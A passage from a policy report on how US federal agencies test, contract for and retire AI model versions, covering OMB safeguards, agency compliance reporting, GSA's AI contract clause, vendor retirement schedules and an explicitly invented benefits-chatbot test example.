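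The agency writes down the pass mark for the new version, both overall and for each group, before anyone sees a result. A mark chosen afterwards is easy to adjust to fit the results, especially when the vendor's end date is close. Standards can weaken quickly under pressure, as when British police chiefs loosened their face-matching threshold a month after tightening it.

Testing both versions with the same instructions is a fair way to see what happens if the agency changes only the model, but it may understate what the new version can do. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, quoted in *Prompt Migration* (2025), warns that instructions written for other models may not work immediately because GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and guesses less at unstated rules. The agency should therefore also test the new version with revised instructions. The contractor should revise them using questions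 that are not in the test, or the instructions may end up fitted to the test questions.

The scoring rule can change how large the gap between two models appears. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions, 50 times each. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when answers had to match the exact format, but only 0.04 points below when small formatting errors were allowed. A claimant reading an answer would probably not notice such errors, but software that files the answer automatically could fail.

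Models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Across all their comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 cases in which a newer version had become reliably worse at answering a question. In a single run of each version, the answer changed from right to wrong in only 87 of those cases, and also in 88 cases where the newer version was not reliably worse. One run over hundreds of questions is usually enough to compare averages, but the agency should repeat the questions where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

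### An upgrade that wins on average

Suppose the benefits agency tests its chatbot in July 2026, when gpt-4o 2024-11-20 has less than three months left in Azure Government. It compares that version with gpt-4.1 on 1,000 questions. To pass, gpt-4.1 must answer at least as many correctly overall as the older version, and no group's score may fall by more than three points. All the results in this example are invented.

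| Language of the question | Questions | gpt-4o right | gpt-4.1 right | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 700 | 567 (81%) | 623 (89%) | +8 |
| Spanish | 200 | 156 (78%) | 138 (69%) | −9 |
| Other | 100 | 70 (70%) | 72 (72%) | +2 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **793 (79.3%)** | **833 (83.3%)** | **+4** |

The new version scores higher on average but fails the test. To check whether its worse Spanish result is due to chance, the agency looks at the 38 Spanish questions that only one version got right. The old version got 28 of them and the new version got 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in 200. The two-point gain for other languages could easily be due to chance.

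If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month in the same proportions, the upgrade would reduce wrong answers by 4,000 a month overall. English speakers would get 5,600 fewer wrong answers, while Spanish speakers would get 1,800 more.

The agency could move the English questions to gpt-4.1 and keep gpt-4o for Spanish while the contractor works on the instructions. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried a similar idea as a proof of concept with small open models, sending risky cases back to the old version. They found no single warning sign that worked across all tasks and updates. A rule based on language is easier to check, but it can last only until Microsoft retires gpt-4o on 1 October. If gpt-4.1 still fails in Spanish by then, the agency could test gpt-5.1 or send Spanish speakers to phone staff.

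### The case for keeping the old version

If an agency has tested a model on its own cases, a newer model's later release date can't replace that evidence. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a study across several medical centres, found that later models generally scored higher, but scores varied widely among models released in the same period. It recommends that hospitals consider freezing the version they use and re-evaluating before any upgrade.

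Staff also know how the old model fails, whereas a new one may fail in ways they don't check for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the instructions had never stated. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that were easy to skim, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. The benefits chatbot may have been giving out the phone number for years without being told to, in which case nobody would have thought to test for it.

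Government should give two people with the same facts the same answer. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares three chatbots' answers to 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the answers closer to medical guidelines, and others took them further away. An agency that changes models may have to explain to an appeals board why it treated claimants differently before the change.

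Upgrades can also damage work that was going well:

- Xu and Wu compared the three OpenAI models on three sets of questions. In all nine comparisons, some questions got reliably better and others reliably worse. In the six where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got worse.
- *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) swapped newer models into software that judges search results. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 produced a regression rate of 22.6%, a measure of how much the newer version lost of what the older one could do.
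- In *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks*, GPT-5.2 did much better overall than GPT-3.5, but its performance was 14% lower on DNA analysis and 50% lower on restriction mapping, which locates the points where enzymes cut DNA.
- *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured bias in the characters that five OpenAI models invented. Bias did not fall steadily, and it often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. An agency moving from gpt-4o to gpt-4.1 should not assume that the move will reduce bias.

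Sometimes the software around the model also fails. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines thousands of code changes in which developers replaced models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn. Some replacements rejected settings that the old model had accepted. Some programs hid the failure, including a dog-breed app that answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A benefits tool that failed this way could send the same default answer to every claimant.

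### How strong that case is

The case for keeping a model weakens as it falls further behind. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* pooled results from biomedical exams and found 59.3% accuracy for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 81.9% for GPT-4, and 90.1% for GPT-4o and o1, with the last step cutting the error rate almost in half. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that ChatGPT-5 improved on ChatGPT-4o almost uniformly across topics, while Gemini's progress was uneven. Changes between neighbouring versions can be much smaller, and in Xu and Wu's tests the change in the average ranged from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 7.3. An agency that is one version behind may lose little by waiting, but one still using a 2023 model is probably giving up a lot of accuracy.

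Test results also go out of date when benefit rules or the mix of claimants change. Knowing a model's failures helps only if somebody has time to catch them, and Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" due to cuts. Consistency is not a reason to keep a model either if it is consistently wrong about the same group.

Much of the breakage Kim found happened because projects waited too long to switch models. He estimates that 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, although not all of those projects had broken. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice. It was 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice, perhaps partly because that move required rewriting code and so needed planning. Projects that had been through an earlier retirement were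 just as likely to be late the next time. These were open-source projects, and government teams may plan better, but an agency that keeps using a hosted model until it shuts down risks having to replace it in an emergency.

Returning to an older model can also lose correct judgments. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, while returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments. An agency that switched to a newer model months ago should test the old version again before returning to it.

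All this supports testing before an upgrade and sometimes postponing it. It doesn't support keeping a model indefinitely, or keeping it without a test.

### What OMB requires for high-impact AI

In M-25-21, OMB set seven minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. Agencies must:

- test the AI before using it. If they can't examine the model itself, they can query it and check the outputs, or give the vendor test data.
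- complete an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data, the costs, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
- monitor performance and look for harm after launch.
- train the people who operate the AI.
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
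- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency must stop a high-impact use that lacks these safeguards or whose risks it cannot properly reduce.

OMB doesn't say whether a new model version calls for a new assessment, but it requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change that alters the AI's impact so much that earlier tests would mislead people. Testing the old and new versions side by side can show whether an upgrade qualifies. A nine-point loss for Spanish speakers almost certainly would. An automatic upgrade by the cloud provider could also qualify.

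Agencies can avoid some or all of the safeguards in two ways. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard, but only if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must reassess it if conditions change significantly. OMB's 2025 reporting guidance also requires agencies to report each waiver within 30 days and publish a summary of the justification.

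### What agencies reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the responses and updated inventories that FedScoop collected from 28 agencies that month.

| Agency | What it reported | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All safeguards in place; paused or stopped any use that fell short | It listed only one high-impact use |
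| VA | Safeguard details for 90 deployed uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment | VA GPT and Copilot Chat were not labeled high-impact |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Its inventory showed no completed independent review, and monitoring plans were unfinished |
| State | One pilot retired | No information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
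| EPA | One use relabeled as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot uses relabeled as not high-impact | It did not respond to FedScoop |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory | Everything |

The Justice Department was behind before the deadline. In February, Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* cited an outside analysis that found none of the FBI's deployed high-impact uses had completed the required steps.

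Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department had filled in most of the safeguard information for its more than 50 high-impact uses, but some entries no longer fell under the rules. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabeled a licence-plate tool as a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, although the department had earlier said the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people with open immigration cases were to abscond. ICE did not say why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it retired the tool because of the deadline or because it no longer found the tool useful.

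FedScoop described only one waiver in use. The Energy Department had excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although it also labeled the tool not high-impact, which would have made a waiver unnecessary. The small number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies met the requirements, because an agency that relabels a use or calls it a pilot doesn't need one.

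Auditors should therefore closely examine labels that changed near the deadline. If an agency decides that a use isn't high-impact even though OMB presumes it is, an official must explain why in writing, and the auditor can ask for that document. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) offers a good test, under which the explanation fails if officials repeat the AI's reasons without checking them against the source documents.

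Waivers may become more common. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the directive does not require waivers to have independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly recertification should still apply to high-impact uses.

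### What a decision to keep a model should contain

OPM's memo includes a model waiver request for hiring tools. The agency names the safeguard it wants to waive, explains why, lists the controls that remain, limits the scope and duration, and promises to reassess at least once a year. An agency that keeps a flawed model needs much the same record, with test results added:

- **Reason.** The record states the flaw, how often it occurs, whom it affects, and why the replacement can't take over yet. "The upgrade would be disruptive" isn't enough without a side-by-side test.
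- **Safeguards.** Each one should address this particular flaw. If the safeguard is human review, the agency should plant some known errors and record how many the reviewers catch.
- **Owner.** A named official accepts the risk and has the power to stop the tool. The contractor can't fill this role.
- **Expiry date.** The tool stops on that date unless the owner signs a new decision based on new tests. For a hosted model, the date should fall before the vendor's end date.

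For the benefits chatbot, the agency could record that it is keeping gpt-4o for Spanish questions because gpt-4.1 scored nine points lower. It could also record that bilingual staff check 100 answers a week and that the head of claimant services is responsible for the decision. The decision would expire on 15 September 2026, or as soon as the checks find that the chatbot gave someone a wrong appeal deadline.

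### Choosing what to do

In the table below, a serious flaw is one that can deprive people of money, liberty or health before anyone corrects it. A moderate flaw is one that staff normally catch in time. A replacement is ready when it has passed the side-by-side test for every group. Interruption is costly when stopping the tool would hurt people, for example by delaying benefit payments. The time limits are suggestions. A high-impact use that lacks a required safeguard and has no waiver must stop, regardless of the table.

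| Flaw | Replacement | Cost of interruption | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Ready | Low | Stop now, then restart with the replacement |
| Serious | Ready | High | Replace within days and check every output until then |
| Serious | Not ready | Low | Stop and return the work to staff |
| Serious | Not ready | High | Limit the tool to its safest uses, check every output, and decide again within 30 days |
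| Moderate | Ready | Low or high | Replace during the overlap period |
| Moderate | Not ready | Low | Keep for up to 90 days with sample checks |
| Moderate | Not ready | High | Keep for up to six months with sample checks |
| None known | Ready | Low or high | Replace at the next planned upgrade |
| None known | Not ready | Low or high | Keep, with an expiry date before the vendor's end date |

The benefits chatbot's mistakes on Spanish questions are a moderate flaw as long as claims staff correct them before they affect a payment. The agency can keep the chatbot for up to 90 days, because the replacement isn't ready and claimants can phone instead. If the chatbot gave a wrong appeal deadline, the flaw would be serious, because a claimant who misses the real one may lose the right to appeal. The agency should then stop the chatbot for Spanish speakers the same day.

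## Writing retirement into contracts

If a benefits chatbot gives a claimant the wrong appeal deadline, the agency can take down the web page on its own. But it needs a contract term to make the contractor explain the error, supply a newer model or hand the chatbot's instructions to another company. Contractors have the most reason to accept such terms before they win the work, so an agency that starts planning for retirement only after a model fails is usually too late to get them.

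### What GAO found in 44 contracts

For its April 2026 audit, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, VA and GSA. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. They chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so the results don't show how common each problem is across government.

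VA leaders blamed the two-year wait partly on an approval process that can take a year by itself. Slow awards can also lead to weak terms. FEMA wanted a generative AI tool to help disaster-hit communities draft plans for reducing future damage, but a new contract would have missed its deadlines. The agency instead placed an order on an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add, and the vendor did not have to test the tool after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

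FEMA's contract for the damage-assessment model that confused types of dwelling did not give the agency the rights it needed to share the model's output with other federal agencies and the states. Lacking such rights could also make a model harder to replace, because an agency that can't show old output to a new vendor loses an easy way to compare the old model with the new one.

The Pentagon started Maven, which uses AI to find possible targets in images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the tool quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now writing performance measures into the follow-on contracts before awarding them.

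Other agencies are unlikely to learn from these mistakes. None of the four agencies' AI policies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases, and officials told GAO they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. FEMA staff did not record the dwelling problem or their worry that the model would do worse on images from new regions, so a colleague ordering from the same vendor might not hear about either. Officials said vetted contract terms would help, and VA staff working on benefits claims called their department's standard AI contract language outdated.

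### What OMB requires and what it leaves open

OMB's M-25-22 lists subjects that agencies must cover in AI contracts where they apply. Its provisions on data and testing are firm, but those on model versions are much less so.

| Subject | What OMB asks for | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Data and intellectual property | Clear ownership, and a permanent ban on training public or commercial AI with the agency's nonpublic data unless it consents | Required |
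| Vendor lock-in | Terms that keep switching affordable, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code and models made under the contract, and clear pricing | Required, but the agency chooses the terms |
| Monitoring | The ability to evaluate the AI regularly, for example quarterly or twice a year | Required |
| New versions | Performance standards before release, and a return to the old version if the new one falls short | Encouraged |
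| New AI features | Notice before the vendor adds them | Agencies should consider it |
| Ending use | Criteria for when to stop, such as changes in cost or performance | Where practicable |
| Version name, end date, overlap period | Nothing | Left to the agency |

The monitoring rules can help agencies retire old models. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see, and the vendor must provide the access and time needed. An agency could cite this requirement to demand time to evaluate a new version before it replaces the old one.

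However, OMB also wants agencies to ensure that the components they need to run and monitor their AI stay available for as long as necessary. That protects an agency from a vendor that withdraws a model too early, but OMB has no matching rule for an agency that keeps a model too long.

### GSA's standard clause

GSA has since written a standard clause, 552.239-7001. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June and asked for comments again. It issued the final version in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that stands until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. The effective date was 19 October, but officers could use the clause immediately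 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The clause covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when the government buys a chatbot, or another tool in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's service agreement. It would not cover face-matching software or FEMA's damage-assessment model, so an agency buying that kind of AI has to write its own terms.

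The account by the technology writer Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, sets out the terms on version changes:

- Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to both versions at once, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- If another company retires the model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of receiving that company's notice and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.
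- If a material change makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must report it within seven calendar days of identifying it.
- The agency may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it.

Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access, and that the seven-day deadline starts only after the contractor notices the change. GSA's June draft would have required contractors to announce planned material changes at least 30 days ahead, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). An agency that wants advance notice should write it into the contract separately.

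The final clause gives the government more power to suspend a model than the draft did. In June, GSA proposed letting the government suspend an LLM until the contractor had fixed its performance problems. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the government can now suspend use "at any time". Some who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final text, Will adds, but still worried about how it would work in practice.

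### Pinned versions or automatic upgrades

A contract can pin the model version until the agency approves a change, or let the vendor upgrade at any time. The two differ most when nobody at the agency is paying attention, because automatic upgrades then bring in a model the agency has not tested, while a pinned version runs until the provider withdraws it, or indefinitely if the agency holds the files.

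Automatic upgrades suit an office with no testers, because fixes arrive without any work by its staff. They also suit agencies under pressure to adopt new models quickly, such as the Pentagon with its 30-day rule. But an upgrade that raises the average score can still make some answers worse, as gpt-4.1 did in the Spanish test described earlier. Staff who don't know the model has changed won't look for new mistakes.

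For any tool that affects people's money or rights, pinning the model version is better than upgrading automatically, as long as the pin has an expiry date. Automatic upgrades are usually fine for drafting emails or summarizing meetings, where the user can check the result at once.

Some vendors sell a chat product and choose the models inside it, so they will not pin a model version. The agency can instead ask for notice of each model change and a record of which model gave each answer. GSA's clause is a starting point. Zava reports that, for AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, it requires the contractor to provide a summary of which models the system used, to the extent that the system records this.

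### Buying a service or a product

Agencies often buy AI as a service, in which the vendor runs the model and supplies its output for as long as the agency pays. Most of the contracts GAO reviewed in depth were for services. GAO concluded that a service is often preferable because AI needs continuing assessment. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated tools said the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than that of the algorithm.

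An AI model bought as a service is easier to retire than one bought as a product, because access normally ends when the contract does. An agency that buys a product can get some of the same protection from a licence that expires, with fixes promised until that date.

A model supplied as a product has one advantage over a hosted model. If a claimant appeals in 2029 against a decision that relied on a model in 2026, an agency that holds the model's files can run the same version again, whereas a hosted version will probably be gone. An agency that uses a hosted model can reduce this problem by keeping the inputs, the outputs and the version name for every decision, but it still won't be able to ask the old model a new question.

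Cost can also decide whether an agency licenses a model. The Army rejected proposals to license targeting AI for its new infantry combat vehicles at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in all. Buyers who choose a product instead can underestimate its cost. Army officials on another project told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of the computing it needs for years afterwards.

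### Draft terms for the benefits chatbot

The draft clauses below are for a hosted chatbot that a contractor runs, and an agency's lawyers would need to adapt them to the contract.

> **Version.** The contractor must use only the model versions listed in Attachment A, including any embedding model. It must not change a version, the host or the standing instructions without the agency's written approval.

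The agency can list an exact version, such as gpt-4.1 2025-04-14, or a family, such as GPT-4.1. Listing a family saves paperwork but lets the contractor switch between releases that may behave differently. The list is easier to update in an attachment than in the body of the contract. The agency should ask for it before the award. Venable reported that, if the contract set no date, GSA's June draft would have given contractors up to 120 days after starting work to disclose the LLMs they used.

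> **Notice.** The contractor must forward every retirement notice from the model's maker or host to the contracting officer and the agency's AI mailbox within two business days. It must give 60 days' notice of any change it plans itself.

According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. That was 61 days' notice, but a contractor that took the full five business days allowed under GSA's clause to pass it on would have left the agency 54. The agency can avoid this delay by owning the cloud account, so that the provider notifies it directly. If the notices go to a shared mailbox, the agency can still read them after the contracting officer changes jobs.

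> **Testing.** The agency may test the live system and any proposed replacement at any time, with its own questions. The contractor and its suppliers must not keep those questions or train on them.

The agency may also let the contractor or an outside laboratory do the testing. Testing by the contractor is cheapest, but the contractor would be grading its own work, so the agency should be able to repeat the tests. The second sentence of the draft matters because the provider of a hosted model receives each test question the agency sends. Testing the live chatbot is better than testing the model alone, because a mistake may come from the handbook search or the instructions.

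An evaluation window is useless to an agency without its own test questions, as Zava points out. The agency should also keep those questions and its grading rules in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing tools to shut down on the day Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire, so a team that relied on them would have lost its tests when it needed them.

> **Overlap.** The contractor must keep the old and new versions available together for at least 60 days. If the host allows less, the contractor must show the agency the host's notice and keep both versions available for the whole period the host allows.

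Fifteen days is too short for the chatbot. If two graders split the answers and spend three minutes on each, grading 1,000 questions on two versions takes 100 hours, or about six working days per grader. If the new version fails in Spanish, the contractor might take two weeks to revise the instructions, and grading the new answers would take another three days. The total is about 19 working days, which just fits into 30 calendar days if nothing else goes wrong. The agency can save three of those days by grading the old version before the overlap begins.

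The length should not depend on whether the contractor calls a version major or minor. Vendors number their releases as they please, so a contractor could argue that the move from 4o to 4.1 is minor regardless of how it affects answers in Spanish.

> **Known flaws.** Within seven days of learning of a serious flaw in a version the agency uses, the contractor must report the flaw, the people it affects and whether a later version fixes it. This applies even if the version has not changed.

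The last sentence covers a case that GSA's clause misses. That clause requires a report only after a "material change". A laboratory could find bias in an unchanged version, as happened with the British police's face-matching software, and the contractor would not have to report it. The agency has to define "serious", for example as a difference of more than three points between groups. It must also decide whose findings the contractor has to report. If the duty covers only the contractor's own findings, a contractor that never tests will have nothing to report, so the term should also cover flaws that the model's maker has published.

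> **End date.** The contractor must take a version out of service 12 months after its maker releases a replacement or 30 days before the host withdraws it, whichever comes first. The agency may extend the 12-month deadline in writing by up to 90 days at a time, if it has current test results.

For example, Microsoft's suggested replacement for gpt-4o 2024-11-20, gpt-4.1, came out on 14 April 2025, so the contractor would have had to retire the old version by 14 April 2026, more than five months before Microsoft's own retirement date. To keep it for Spanish speakers, the agency would have had to produce its test results. The agency could instead count from the date the replacement reaches its own cloud. That would be fairer to the contractor, but outsiders would find the date harder to check.

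The agency also needs the right to suspend the model immediately in an emergency, as GSA's clause allows, and the contract should state whether payment stops too. Ending the whole contract may take longer. GSA's June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate for cause, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the final clause, Will reports, a contractor terminated for cause owes at most 25% of the order's value toward decommissioning. On a $400,000 order, the agency would have to cover any decommissioning costs above $100,000.

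> **Leaving.** The agency may use and share all outputs. Within 30 days of a request, the contractor must hand over the standing instructions, logs, test results, source documents and any weights trained under this contract, in formats that another vendor can use. The contractor may delete its copies only after handing over these materials.

GSA's clause requires the contractor to delete government data and custom work at the end of the contract, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An agency that hasn't collected its custom-trained model by then could lose it. The agency should ask for the documents behind the chatbot's search as well as the embeddings, because embeddings made with one model don't work with another. OMB tells agencies to start settling formats and access with the vendor as soon as they decide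 not to extend a contract.

> **Price.** During the overlap, the contractor may charge for live use of only one version, and the agency may run up to 10,000 test questions for free. Until the next renewal, the average price per answer must not rise by more than 10%.

If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month, running 1,000 test questions on both versions adds only 2% to a month's use. Testing costs much more if the agency pays for reserved capacity, because it may have to reserve enough for both versions. A limit on the price per answer is safer than a limit on the price per token, because a reasoning model may use many more tokens to answer the same question.

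Discounts can also end while an agency is switching model versions. Anthropic offered Claude to government for $1 per user until 31 October 2026, after a one-month extension (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). The new agreement has a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). An agency that switched versions that autumn could have started out paying a flat $1 per user and ended up paying by usage.

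### Subcontractors, existing contracts and other gaps

A contractor can promise 60 days of overlap only if its own suppliers give it that much time. GSA's clause requires the contractor to pass the terms down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that handles government data. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, objected that the June draft put unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The objection was reasonable, since a company that posts its weights online may have no contract with the vendor that uses them. GSA's final clause relaxed some requirements on foreign control for fully open models, but not for models released with only their weights.

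The agency can retire such a model without the developer's signature by making the main contractor responsible for naming every model in the product, watching for flaws and replacing the model by the end date. The contractor then has a reason to choose suppliers that will cooperate.

Vendors sometimes add AI models that the agency did not request, like the chatbot in GSA's building-maintenance software. GAO warns that buying AI this way, without contract terms that cover it, raises the risk of unexpected costs and of a model that becomes less reliable over time. A clause forbidding new AI features without written approval would help in any software contract, even one that doesn't involve AI at the start.

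Contractors' internal tools are another gap. If a contractor's staff use an LLM to sort paper claims and the agency sees only the sorted pile, GSA's clause may not apply. Will explains that the contracting officer can bring the tool under the clause by identifying it in the contract. The officer has to know about the tool first, so OMB tells agencies to consider asking bidders to disclose any AI they will use.

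Existing contracts are the hardest to fix. GSA lets contracting officers add its clause to them, but changing a commercial contract usually requires the vendor's agreement. The agency has the most leverage just before it renews, which for the benefits chatbot was September 2026. Missing that chance could mean another year without the terms.

Terms should improve sooner for orders through GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, its catalogue of preapproved vendors and prices. Wiley reported that GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November 2026. FEMA bought its planning tool through the Schedule, so a similar order today would probably include the right to test that FEMA lacked. Orders placed before the change may need separate amendments.

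GSA's clause does not automatically apply to contracts that other agencies write, or to the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements, which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon signed four of these agreements with leading AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Pentagon negotiators would have to ask for every retirement term themselves.

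## Setting rules on versions and end dates

A contract term binds only one contractor, but a rule can cover every model an agency runs, including those that no contractor supplies. Four kinds of rule can lead an agency to retire an old version: the vendor's retirement schedule, a requirement to use the newest models, a ban on technology its maker no longer supports, and an approval or legal exemption that expires on a fixed date. The hardest case for all four is a flawed model that an agency runs on its own machines.

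### Vendor schedules

Microsoft closes a model version to new customers in Azure Government 12 months after the version launches in the commercial cloud, and shuts it down 18 months after that launch. Customers can test the replacement in the commercial cloud about 90 days before the shutdown and in the government cloud about 30 days before. If the replacement reaches the government cloud late, Microsoft extends the old version so that the two overlap for at least 30 days. It sends notices at least 60 days and at least 30 days before the shutdown.

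The actual end dates often differ from the policy. The table compares the end date Microsoft gave for Azure Government with the date 18 months after the one in each version's name.

| Version | 18 months after its date | Government end date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o 2024-05-13 | 13 November 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Over 4 months |
| gpt-4o 2024-11-20 | 20 May 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Over 4 months |
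| o3-mini 2025-01-31 | 31 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 days |
| gpt-4.1 2025-04-14 | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 | 12 months |
| gpt-5.1 2025-11-13 | 13 May 2027 | 15 May 2027 | 2 days |

Three of the five versions got months of extra time, and gpt-4.1 outlasts the newer gpt-5.1 because it got an extra year. Government customers do not always get more time than commercial ones. The May 2024 version of gpt-4o left Azure Government in March 2026, while Microsoft planned to keep it in the commercial cloud until October. An auditor should therefore take the retirement date from the current schedule or a cloud query, and check it again each quarter. Under the 18-month rule, GPT-5.6 would last until about January 2028, but that is an estimate.

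Under the June schedule, Microsoft was due to retire all three embedding models, which chatbots use to search documents, from Azure Government on 15 April 2027. It had named no replacement for any of them. An agency that reprocessed its whole handbook to move from ada-002 to text-embedding-3-large might have to do it again within months. The agency should ask Microsoft what will replace text-embedding-3-large before it starts.

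Microsoft's automatic upgrades don't reach every deployment. On a model's end date, a tool on shared capacity stops working if its region has no matching replacement, and a tool on reserved capacity stops if nobody has moved it to another model. Claimants would notice a chatbot that stopped working, but not an untested upgrade. Reserved-capacity customers also tend to get new models later, because Microsoft launches each model on shared capacity first.

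Changing contractors can also cut off an agency's access to an old version. Once a version is deprecated, Microsoft allows new deployments only from a subscription that has used that exact version before, and a new subscription in the same organization doesn't inherit the right. If the benefits agency replaces its chatbot contractor in the version's last six months, the new firm's subscription can't run the old version, even to compare it with the replacement. The agency avoids this if it owns the subscription itself.

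Thirty days is barely enough to test the chatbot, but the agency can start before the replacement reaches the government cloud. It can write test questions that contain no personal data and run them in the commercial cloud up to 60 days earlier. It can then use the 30-day overlap to check whatever differs in the government cloud, such as the limit on document length.

OpenAI, which also sells its models directly to developers, sets its own shutdown dates. It scheduled a group of dated gpt-5 and o3 versions to shut down in December 2026, according to Private DevOps, a consultancy's blog. The versions would be 14 to 20 months old by then, roughly in line with Microsoft's policy. An agency that uses the same model through OpenAI in one office and through Azure in another has to track two end dates.

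Of the four rules, only a vendor schedule works without any effort from the agency, because the provider turns the model off. But vendors don't set the dates according to how well a model serves claimants. Microsoft's policy describes newer models spreading to more regions as older ones retire and free up capacity. A version can run until its retirement date despite a serious bias, and is retired then even if it works well. The schedule doesn't cover models whose files an agency or contractor holds.

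### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the boldest rule so far on keeping AI models up to date on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

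Hegseth also wrote in the memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks that a model won't behave as its users intend. He listed testing and authorizations to operate among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

There is a reasonable case for this, because the enemy may be using a newer model and an old one keeps making mistakes that its successor would avoid. But a new version can also be worse at a particular job, as the tests of successive OpenAI models showed, and 30 days leaves little time to check. The benefits chatbot needed about 19 working days to test, fix and retest, and 30 days includes only about 21. The department's security review would have to run at the same time.

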